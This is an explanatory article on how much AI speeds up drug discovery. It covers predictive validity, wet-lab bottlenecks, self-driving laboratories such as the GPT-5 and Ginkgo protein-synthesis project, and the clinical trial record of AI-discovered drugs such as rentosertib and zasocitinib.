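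Higher hit rates show that predictors agree better with a binding test, not that they agree better with outcomes in patients. Suppose that binding strength has a correlation of 0.3 with usefulness in patients, and that a predictor is correlated with usefulness only through binding. Its correlation with usefulness is then 0.3 times its correlation with binding. Improving the predictor's correlation with binding from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its correlation with usefulness from 0.15 to 0.27, which is still below the 0.3 a laboratory would get by measuring binding accurately. A perfect binding predictor could replace the measurement at a much lower cost, but the company would learn nothing more about patients.

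So current design models mostly deliver more and cheaper candidates. These were probably already plentiful, since public databases hold more than a million molecules with some biological activity, while only thousands of drugs are on the market (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). Shaywitz also describes an essay in which Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro, argues that AI has become good at making molecules for a given target, but researchers often don't know which target would treat the disease.

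*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective that Shaywitz wrote with Andreas Bender, Scannell and others, compares equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages. According to Shaywitz, improving success rates in human trials, especially around Phase 2, matters most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind, because researchers have plenty of data and quick feedback there.

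In an essay for the OECD, Szalay argues that in the earliest phases of discovery, reducing the number of experiments saves more than lowering the failure rate would. Szalay cites an estimate that AI guidance across all steps could save slightly over $1 billion per new drug, assuming developers concentrate on the most valuable uses. Szalay's argument is compatible with Scannell's view if it is only about early costs. It doesn't follow that more drugs would be approved.

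Scannell has been consistently sceptical of the more ambitious claims for AI, though less so of AI itself. He told Lubroth that data from poor biological models would only increase "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He thinks some early AI drug companies made this mistake by choosing tests that were easy to automate. But he is enthusiastic about companies that start with a realistic test, often based on human data, and then use AI to run it at larger scale. This fits the arithmetic above, in which volume becomes more useful as validity rises.

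Some kinds of evidence seem to improve validity. Scannell and colleagues report that drug projects are about twice as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports the choice of target. AI might help more directly through virtual cells, models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. If the predicted responses matched what happens in patients, a virtual cell could help researchers choose the right target as well as the right molecule.

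The main obstacle is the narrow range of the data. According to Shaywitz's account of Koller's analysis, datasets with hundreds of millions of single cells still cover relatively few drugs or genetic changes, in relatively few types of cell. It is hard to tell from the number of cells how well a model will predict the effects of a change that nobody has measured. A virtual cell could also predict perfectly how laboratory cells behave and still be a poor guide to patients, as a binding predictor could, because laboratory cells may differ from the cells involved in the disease.

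Better tests of this kind would be worth a lot of money. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the overall predictive validity of discovery and preclinical work from 0.5 to 0.7 could add hundreds of millions of dollars to the expected value of each drug entering Phase 1. But the company that pays for the improvement often can't keep most of that value. It can patent a molecule, but competitors can learn from its early trial results which target works and make their own drugs against it. Proven targets have become crowded, and according to Koller's figures for 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in development involved just 37 targets.

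## How fast laboratories can test predictions

Even if a predictor cuts the number of candidates from hundreds to ten, laboratories still have to test those ten. For drugs and proteins, the first tests happen in a wet laboratory, where people or robots handle liquids, cells and chemicals. Automation can greatly shorten some of this work, but other parts take as long as cells take to grow.

### Where the time goes

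To test whether a new protein kills cancer cells, a team orders DNA that encodes the protein, puts it into bacteria, grows them and purifies the protein. Meanwhile, the team grows the cancer cells. It then runs the assay by adding the protein to the cells, waiting and measuring how many survive. If the protein works, animal studies come next. R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world* also mentions supporting tasks, such as ordering reagents, setting up notebook entries and feeding the data into the next round of design.

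The steps take very different amounts of time, roughly as follows:

| Step | Typical time | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting DNA or chemicals made to order | Days to weeks | Suppliers and queues |
| Growing a bacterial culture | Overnight | Mostly biology |
| Growing human cells 1,000-fold | About 10 days | Biology |
| Reading a plate of finished samples | Minutes | Equipment |
| Standard toxicity study in rodents | 28 or 90 days of dosing | The exposure being studied |
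| Standard cancer study in rats | About two years | The exposure being studied |

A 1,000-fold increase in cells takes ten doublings, and many human cell lines divide about once a day. Robots can tend more flasks, but each flask still takes about ten days. Laboratories can sometimes avoid the wait by freezing large stocks of cells in advance. They cannot avoid it in a 90-day toxicity study, which measures the effects of 90 days of exposure.

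Failures add to all of these times. If a four-week assay gives a usable result 70% of the time, and the team discovers failures only at the end, it waits 5.7 weeks on average (4 ÷ 0.7). Halving the failure rate would reduce this to 4.7 weeks. So more reliable equipment can shorten the wait for a result even when biology fixes the length of the assay.

### How a self-driving laboratory chooses experiments

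A self-driving laboratory runs in a loop. Its software fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of each experiment the laboratory could do next and estimates how far off each prediction might be. A selection rule then picks a batch of experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the software updates the model.

The usual version of this is Bayesian optimisation. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes it as a balance between testing promising conditions and testing uncertain ones. A simple rule scores each option by adding the uncertainty to the predicted result, and the robot tests the option with the highest score. If the model predicts a yield of 10 ± 1 for one mixture and 9 ± 3 for another, they score 11 and 12, so the robot tests the second. The second mixture will probably yield less than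 the first, but it has a greater chance of yielding much more, and its result will improve the model more.

In 2020, a team at the University of Liverpool reported a mobile robot chemist that completed 688 experiments in 8 days. The robot drove between ordinary laboratory instruments, mixing candidate catalysts that use light to produce hydrogen from water and measuring how much gas each mixture gave off. The search covered ten variables, mostly the amounts of different ingredients, and ended with mixtures about six times as active as those it started with. The robot ran the experiments in about 43 batches, and the software could learn from the results after each one.

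Language models can now choose which experiments to run. They start with a lot of chemical knowledge that a purely statistical model would have to learn from data, but they don't always learn from new results. In a 2025 study cited by Hur and Lee, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results so that they no longer matched the experiments, and several language-model agents often kept choosing the same experiments. An agent that ignores results gains nothing from a second round of experiments, so Hur and Lee propose passing both the agent's prior knowledge and the laboratory's results through a statistical model. They have not yet reported any tests of this system.

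### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to choose experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that people operate remotely through software. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness of each sample. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

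GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each holding 20 microlitres. A plate contained 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, it designed 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram for the best published mixture.

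Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error meant that glucose and ribose were the only reagents added to each well, so the plate produced no protein.

People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and loaded the reagents. When copies of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, staff reformulated several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and improved the DNA and the cell extract. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had the new DNA and extract, internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. With so many changes at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning.

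The record also depended on staff retesting the best mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The $422 mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because the wells let in less oxygen. Of the six mixtures that Smith, Wong and colleagues list as their best, it was the cheapest in tubes but had the lowest yield in the plates. The six had similar results in tubes, so their exact order may be partly luck. Still, the fast plate test was an imperfect guide to the slower tube test, even within one laboratory.

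OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says its results cover only one protein and one production system. Smith, Wong and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, and six reached yields high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

Waiting for the biology took up only a small part of this project's six months, since six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, or about 3% of the total. Some rounds had over 100 plates, and their incubations were staggered because the robots could not fill them all at once. But most of the time probably went on dispensing, queueing, buying reagents and fixing problems. The incubation time was also partly a choice. Some plates got only six hours, with shaking, and others got up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, depending on which machines were free. The last three rounds took two months,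 or about three weeks each, so a better-organised laboratory might have been several times faster. A newer model than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, might also need fewer rounds.

Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 160 mixtures a day, nearly twice the Liverpool robot's 86. But the robot completed about five rounds a day, while Ginkgo's laboratory completed one a month, so the robot had far more opportunities to change what it tested.

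### A thousand tests at once, thirteen rounds a year

A laboratory that runs a four-week assay one test at a time gets 13 results a year. If robots let it run 1,000 tests in parallel, it gets 13,000 results, but it still has only 13 chances a year to use the results to decide what to test next. Starting a new batch of 1,000 every week would produce 52,000 results a year, but the team would have to design each batch before the previous three had finished.

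If preparing samples and analysing data add two weeks to each round, the laboratory completes eight to nine rounds a year. Software and robots that removed those two weeks would bring it back to 13, a 1.5x speed-up. Further improvements in planning would not help without a quicker assay.

More tests per round can reduce the number of rounds a project needs, but with steeply diminishing returns. As an illustration, suppose a process starts working at some threshold among a million settings arranged in order, and each test shows whether the threshold is above or below the setting tested. A single test can halve the range. Nine tests in parallel can cut it to a tenth, and in general k tests divide it by k + 1. With a four-week assay:

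| Tests per round | Rounds needed | Total tests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 weeks |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 24 weeks |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 12 weeks |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 8 weeks |

Running 9 tests per round instead of 1 saves more than a year and requires 34 extra tests, while running 999 instead of 99 saves four weeks and requires 1,701 extra tests.

Rounds of testing matter even more when a good design has to be built up in steps. In a protein of 100 amino acids, each position could hold any of 19 other amino acids, which gives 1,900 possible single changes and about 1.1 billion combinations of three changes. If each change helps a little on its own, a laboratory can test all the single changes, keep the best, and repeat this twice, using fewer than 6,000 tests over three rounds. To be sure of finding the best combination in one round, it would have to test all 1.1 billion.

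This shortcut fails if the three changes help only in combination, since none of them would stand out in the first round. A good predictor could then be more useful than extra rounds, because it might identify the combination without intermediate steps. Testing more candidates per round is also more useful than adding rounds when the candidates are largely unrelated. If a company wants to know which of 1,000 unrelated molecules bind to a protein, the first 500 results will not help much in choosing the next 500, so it might as well test them all at once.

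Laboratories can also run more rounds of experiments by using a quicker measurement. Hur and Lee suggest using a quick hardness test to estimate a metal's tensile strength, which is normally measured by pulling a sample apart. Their agent would order the slow test only when the estimate was too uncertain. They warn that this works within one family of alloys and can fail if the metal has hidden pores, because pores can make it break without affecting its hardness. So a faster measurement can have lower predictive validity, and judging by the arithmetic in the previous section, the extra speed is often not worth the lost validity.

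### When an experiment goes wrong

Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo have shown that AI agents can handle some failures themselves. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model agents controlled an apparatus that uses microwave pulses to manipulate microscopic magnetic defects in diamond. After people built the apparatus and set its safety limits, the agents chose a question, worked out the theory and ran the measurements.

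They asked how many calibration measurements are needed to predict how these defects respond to any sequence of pulses of a certain kind. An agent proved that the minimum is L² + 1 for sequences of up to L pulses. For up to three pulses that is 10, whereas the original proposal gave an upper limit of 91. The agents then tested the result on pulse sequences they had left out of the calibration.

The first run met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had set in advance, but it failed two control checks. The signal had drifted upwards by 7.6% over the morning, then jumped another 2.9% at about the time someone switched on the room lights. The agents classed the run as inconclusive, even though the result agreed with their theory. They changed the order of the measurements, kept the criteria the same and ran the experiment again for six hours. The second run passed every check and measured 40.0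 ± 0.4, against a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

This is good evidence that agents can reject a flattering result, but the conditions were favourable. The agents recorded data every second, so a spoiled run set them back hours, whereas the same mistake in a four-week assay would have set them back a month. The measurements were so quick that the experiment was arguably not the main bottleneck. The agents spent about 30 hours rejecting 75 proposals before settling on a question.

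More can go wrong in wet laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a continuously updated digital copy of a robotic workbench and simulates each instruction before the robot carries it out. The simulation catches many mistakes. In one case, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough 0.8 millimetres too short for them. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips.

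The simulator missed a subtler problem. An agent had to dilute four dyes twofold, eleven times in a row, but each step diluted three of them only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. The agent noticed this and suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched side-view video of the wells and found two causes. The pipette tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so they carried about 70% of the dye into the next well instead of 50%. Some tips were also pressing against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over the full depth brought each dilution to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold.

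These small errors compound. Eleven perfect halvings dilute a sample about 2,000-fold, but eleven dilutions of 1.45 times dilute it only about 60-fold, so the last well would hold roughly 34 times as much dye as intended. In a drug test, an error like that could greatly change the apparent dose at which the drug works. The team also used only coloured water, to keep biological complexity out of the test. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups, gradual drift and unnoticed failures among the problems of real biological experiments.

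### Why most laboratories are not automated

Much of the skill needed to avoid such failures is tacit, meaning that people can't easily put it into words. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work in laboratories or in the field. Fusion researchers who make delicate fuel capsules judge partly by feel whether a capsule is right. Neuroscientists implant sensors in rodents' brains. The scientists considered some of this work too risky to entrust to an AI, since one slip could waste months. They mostly wanted AI to keep track of tasks, organise the laboratory's knowledge and do chores.

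The point about training data is strong, even though the sample was only twelve people and most of them were thinking of chatbots when they talked about AI. A model trained on text can't learn a skill that nobody has written down, and Hou and colleagues point out that even video doesn't record how an object feels. Researchers can still pass on some know-how by writing instruction files that show agents how they do particular tasks, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes, but only what they can put into words.

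Robots also tend to handle a narrow range of tasks. Delley and colleagues explain that moving a procedure from a human bench to a robot requires special programming, calibration and a lot of trial and error with each liquid. This is worthwhile for a procedure that a laboratory will run thousands of times. But scientists doing exploratory research constantly change their procedures, and may no longer need one by the time an engineer has automated it. AI agents that write and debug robot protocols could change this, but Ginkgo deliberately did not give GPT-5 that job. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that ChemAgents, a system that physically carried out seven chemistry tasks, showed that it could perform prescribed tasks but not that it would work in a different laboratory.

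Cost also limits testing. According to Hou and colleagues, robotic arms for jobs such as pipetting are too expensive and inflexible for most academic laboratories, which still do this work by hand. Cloud laboratories spread equipment costs over many users, but each experiment still uses materials. Smith, Wong and colleagues report that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. Replacing the remaining staff with AI would therefore not make the tests much cheaper.

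Automation might help more with missing negative results. Scientists mostly publish what worked, so predictors are trained on few failures. Delley and colleagues give this as one reason predictors are still not accurate enough. They report that 60% to over 80% of the top-ranked designs in leading protein-binder projects fail in the laboratory. A robotic laboratory can record every failed experiment in a standard format at almost no extra cost, but companies own many of these laboratories and have little reason to share the data with competitors.

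### The laboratories now under construction

Governments and companies are spending heavily to expand testing capacity. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. The US government's Genesis Mission will connect the experimental facilities of the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies. Britain has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory at the University of Liverpool, where the mobile robot chemist operated.

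Google DeepMind has set up a wet laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. It also pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped produce. Lila Sciences, a US company that raised $235 million in a 2025 funding round, is building what it calls AI Science Factories. Lila's *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* describes a loop in which AI proposes molecules or materials and the factories test them at scale.

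Most of this spending should raise throughput, and it could also cut latency where scientists now wait to use machines. Google DeepMind notes that many researchers already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. It acknowledges that automated laboratories suit only some fields, and that cells and chemical reactions will take as long as before.

Little measured output is available to compare with these budgets, but Ginkgo's figures are among the clearest. The whole GPT-5 project, including plates outside the six main rounds, tested 36,000 mixtures and produced almost 150,000 data points in six months. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests inorganic materials, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots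 sometimes stop until a graduate student logs in and fixes the problem.

Counting experiments can also exaggerate what a laboratory has found. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers published a correction in January 2026, revising their claims about the novelty of the materials and the success of the syntheses.

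## The clinical record of AI-discovered drugs

By December 2025, at least 117 drugs that AI had helped discover or develop had entered human trials. So far they seem to pass Phase 1 more often than other drugs, and Phase 2 about as often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). One drug that some people count as AI-discovered could win approval in early 2027.

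### What counts as AI-discovered

AI can find a drug's target, design the molecule, or match an existing drug to a new disease (repurposing). Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, is the clearest case of AI discovery because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. PharmaVoice reports that Recursion licensed REC-4881, a repurposed drug, from Takeda after AI identified its mechanism as a promising treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, in which hundreds or thousands of precancerous polyps grow in the bowel.

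Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is harder to classify. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Researchers already knew its target, a protein called TYK2. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

Physics-based simulation calculates how atoms attract and repel each other, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data. If simulation counts as AI, the first AI-discovered drug is decades old. Chemists used computer models of its target's structure to design dorzolamide, a glaucoma drug that reached the market in the mid-1990s, but few people would call it AI-discovered.

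These choices can bias a tally of successes and failures. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) includes SGR-2921, a failed cancer drug from Schrödinger, whose platform is also physics-based. Anyone who counts SGR-2921 as an AI failure should probably count zasocitinib as an AI success. Leaving out both would also be reasonable.

AI is sometimes part of the treatment rather than the discovery. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a Phase 3 trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose tumour targets for each cancer patient. The companies have announced that the trial met its endpoints. Primack and Rychlewski see this use of AI as decision-making about individual patients more than drug development. That seems right, but the trial is probably the strongest late-stage result involving AI.

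### Success rates in Phase 1 and Phase 2

The most recent comparison, published by IQVIA in May 2026, uses three years of data from small companies to compare programmes with verified AI involvement with other programmes at similar companies. The AI programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, substantially higher than the others'. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI drugs have got through Phase 3 to compare.

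The equal Phase 2 rates are encouraging. If AI had only helped weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2. They didn't, so a larger share of AI drugs than of other drugs got through both phases. But the AI group is small, and success rates across the whole industry did not change from the previous year.

Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues counted 117 drugs from 63 companies in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*. IntuitionLabs reports that 60 of the drugs had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. These figures aren't success rates, because many of the other drugs were still in trials, and a completed trial can show that a drug doesn't work.

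*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first analysis of these drugs' success rates. Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-first biotechnology companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015, including vaccines, repurposed drugs and drugs against AI-discovered targets. They reported success rates of 80–90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, these rates represent 21 successes out of 24 and 4 out of 10. About two years later, Haque and colleagues found fewer drugs with Phase 2 results, so the two groups must have classified drugs differently.

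With so few trials, the true success rates could be quite different from the reported ones. The 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 97% for Phase 1 and about 12% to 74% for Phase 2. The Phase 2 result is therefore compatible with AI making drugs much less likely to succeed, much more likely, or no different.

How well AI-discovered drugs appear to perform also depends on the historical success rate used for comparison. Jayatunga and colleagues used a range of 40–65% for Phase 1 and considered 40% normal for Phase 2. According to the FDA's general guide, which AIAIAI.FYI cites, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1 and about 33% from Phase 2. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment-data firm PitchBook puts the Phase 2 average at 29% and so treats the same four successes out of ten as an improvement. If the true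 rate were 29%, four or more successes in ten would happen by chance about a third of the time.

PitchBook suggests that AI might raise a drug's overall chance of success from about 8% to 18%. The choice of baseline can explain most of that increase. Raising the Phase 1 success rate from 52.5% (the middle of the 40–65% range) to 87.5% multiplies the overall chance by 1.67, and raising the Phase 2 rate from 29% to 40% multiplies it by 1.38, which together turn 8% into about 18%. With the FDA's 70% as the Phase 1 baseline and no advantage in Phase 2, the overall chance would rise only to 10%. Both calculations assume that AI-discovered drugs succeed in Phase 3 as often as other drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues assumed this too, according to ProMarket, which describes the net effect they found as positive but modest.

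### Why AI drugs might do better in Phase 1

One explanation is that AI designs better molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the choice of target. AI might have improved the molecules without making the choice of target more reliable, which would fit the gap described earlier between predicting binding and predicting benefit in patients.

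Another possibility is that AI companies picked easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes involve established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety and dosing are less likely. IQVIA's data fit this, since the largest share of the AI programmes in them used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Comparing companies of similar size doesn't correct for this unless the other companies' targets were equally well known.

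But easier projects should also have helped in Phase 2, because a well-studied target is more likely to matter in the disease. If Bender and colleagues are right that AI companies chose easier projects, it is slightly disappointing that AI-discovered drugs only matched other companies' drugs in Phase 2.

Companies also have some control over what counts as a success. Phase 1 rarely shows whether a drug works, so the decision to continue depends partly on money and strategy. A start-up whose investors are waiting for news about its only drug has a strong reason to start Phase 2, while a large company with 50 other drugs might stop. I expect this to inflate the Phase 1 success rates of small companies in general, though IQVIA's comparison should remove much of the effect.

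*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by Meier, Markey and van Langen, presents the 2024 analysis on the website of Boston Consulting Group, whose researchers carried it out. The firm advises drug companies, so it has some interest in good news about AI. But the Phase 2 result is unflattering to AI, and IQVIA, which also sells services to drug companies, found much the same pattern in a separate analysis. Even Insilico's 2025 paper on rentosertib, quoted by IntuitionLabs, says that AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase 2 about as often as others.

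### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find both a new target and a molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars and stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice.

Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as a possible cause of the scarring, and generative AI then designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to nominating a candidate for the formal safety studies that precede human trials. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the cost at about $150,000, but warns that both figures come from the industry itself. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers then supported the drug's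 safety.

The Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients had an equal chance of receiving 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo, which they took for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines. The primary endpoint was safety, and a secondary endpoint was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

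Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 mL. This is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60 mg group's gain runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL, so the true gain could be tiny or very large.

IntuitionLabs also reports that only 67% of the 60 mg group completed treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. The 60 mg group had only 18 patients, so losing a third of them makes its average less reliable. Liver problems could also limit how many patients can take the drug for a year or more.

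Insilico gave the first Phase 3 patient rentosertib in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. If the trial reproduces the 119 mL difference, that would be strong evidence that AI can find useful targets, though from only one drug.

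### Drugs for known targets

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients with moderate to severe psoriasis had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Takeda, which now owns the drug, has applied for US approval. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the FDA accepted the application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. The European regulator is also reviewing the drug.

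These are excellent results, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can choose targets, because other people had already done that. They suggest that computation can help find a very good molecule for a target that works. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to machine learning and how much to the physics simulation.

GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, also acts on a known target, the protein TSLP. Generate:Biomedicines used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. In a Phase 1 trial with 96 patients, the antibody had a half-life of about 89 days, so patients might need only one injection every six months. Two Phase 3 trials, planned for 786 people each, should have results in late 2028 or early 2029.

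The evidence for REC-4881, the repurposed polyp drug, is much weaker. The total size or number of polyps fell by a median of 43% after 13 weeks, but IntuitionLabs notes that this result comes from 12 patients in an open-label study, in which everyone knows who is taking the drug. PharmaVoice reports that most patients still had fewer or smaller polyps 12 weeks after they stopped taking the drug. The trial should finish in 2027.

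### Why some candidates failed

Several AI drugs seem to have failed because the biological idea behind them was wrong or incomplete. BenevolentAI used AI to choose the target of BEN-2293, an eczema cream. In a four-week Phase 2a trial with 91 adults, the cream was safe but did not meet its goals for reducing itch or inflammation. If the target mattered little in eczema, a better molecule probably wouldn't have helped much, although a single trial can't rule out a problem with the dose or the cream.

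Verge Genomics had a similar result with VRG50635, its drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The company expected the drug to lower neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood, but in a small early trial the level rose. The drug failed on efficacy before it reached Phase 2, so the rule that Phase 1 tests the molecule and Phase 2 tests the target doesn't always hold.

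Recursion's REC-994 looked more promising at first. The company was testing it for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. In Phase 2, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion still dropped the drug in May 2025, and *AI in Drug Discovery* cites limited efficacy as a reason. Early gains on a secondary measure often don't last, which is grounds for caution about rentosertib too.

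Schrödinger ended its SGR-2921 programme in August 2025 after two patients died from effects of the treatment during a Phase 1 dose-escalation trial. It isn't clear whether a problem with the molecule or the blocking of its target, a protein called CDC7, caused the deaths. If blocking CDC7 is dangerous at useful doses, improving the molecule would not make it safe.

Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons. During a $1.5 billion cost-cutting programme, Bristol Myers Squibb stopped developing EXS4318, which it had obtained from the British AI company Exscientia. Generate:Biomedicines took an antibody against the COVID-19 virus from computational design to clinical trials in 17 months, then paused it because the market had changed. Calculations of success rates usually treat such cases as failures, although these decisions reveal little about the quality of the drug.

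### The companies

The failures have hurt companies that presented AI as their main advantage. BenevolentAI announced up to 180 layoffs after the eczema trial, and Verge moved from developing its own drugs to offering its AI platform to partners. Recursion bought Exscientia, its closest rival, in November 2024 in a deal worth $688 million when the companies agreed to it. Six months later, Recursion cut three clinical-stage drugs and paused a fourth, REC-4539, which entered a new Phase 1 trial in April 2026.

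Investors are still interested in AI drug discovery. IntuitionLabs' *AI drug discovery FDA approvals* reports that Chai Discovery, whose antibody-design model achieved the 16% hit rate described earlier, was valued at $3.8 billion in a July 2026 funding round, two years after its founding. Eli Lilly agreed in March 2026 to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, but only $115 million, about 4%, was upfront. The rest depends on later progress, so Insilico still bears most of the risk of failure.

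Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created to turn AlphaFold into drugs, has raised the most money with the least clinical evidence. It raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected human trials by the end of 2025 and then by the end of 2026. At the end of July 2026, IntuitionLabs found no named drug candidate or confirmed permission to start a US trial. The best structure predictor in the world did not produce a clinical drug within five years, though the delay doesn't show that the technology has failed.

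Primack and Rychlewski report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. They also quote the perspective *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, which calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the situation to sports cars queueing at a slow toll booth. It also cites the biotechnology investor Bruce Booth, who worries that an abundance of new drug candidates will worsen the industry's productivity problems.

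### Time saved before the clinic

AI has probably saved years of discovery work on some drugs. Insilico's chief executive says that the company typically needs 13 months to nominate a candidate, compared with about 4.5 years for traditional methods. The table shows what this would do to the total, if a candidate then needs a year to reach its first human trial, as rentosertib did, and nine years for trials and review:

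| Stage | Traditional discovery | Insilico's typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Start to candidate | 4.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Candidate to first human trial | 1 year | 1 year |
| Trials and review | 9 years | 9 years |
| Total | 14.5 years | 11.1 years |

Discovery becomes about four times as fast, and the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. Getting a good drug 3.4 years earlier would matter a lot to patients, but the saving may be smaller. BioSpace cites an industry survey that puts the traditional time at 2.5 to 4 years and Insilico's at 12 to 18 months. At the low end of both ranges, AI would save 1.5 years and make the whole process about 1.14 times as fast.

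These times are for single drugs at a company that already has working software and staff. Haque and colleagues found that AI drug companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to their first Phase 1 trial, according to IntuitionLabs. Much of that time presumably went into building the company, so later drugs should be quicker.

Fast discovery also doesn't help patients if the drug fails. Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo found DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in under 12 months. It entered Phase 1 in January 2020 and was often called the first AI-designed drug in human trials. Sumitomo abandoned the drug within two years because it did not meet the study's criteria. The company found out sooner that it had the wrong drug, which saves some money.

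Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so an approval in early 2027 would come about seven years later. That is fast by industry standards, but it was possible at least partly because the drug had a large effect that doctors could see on the skin within 16 weeks.

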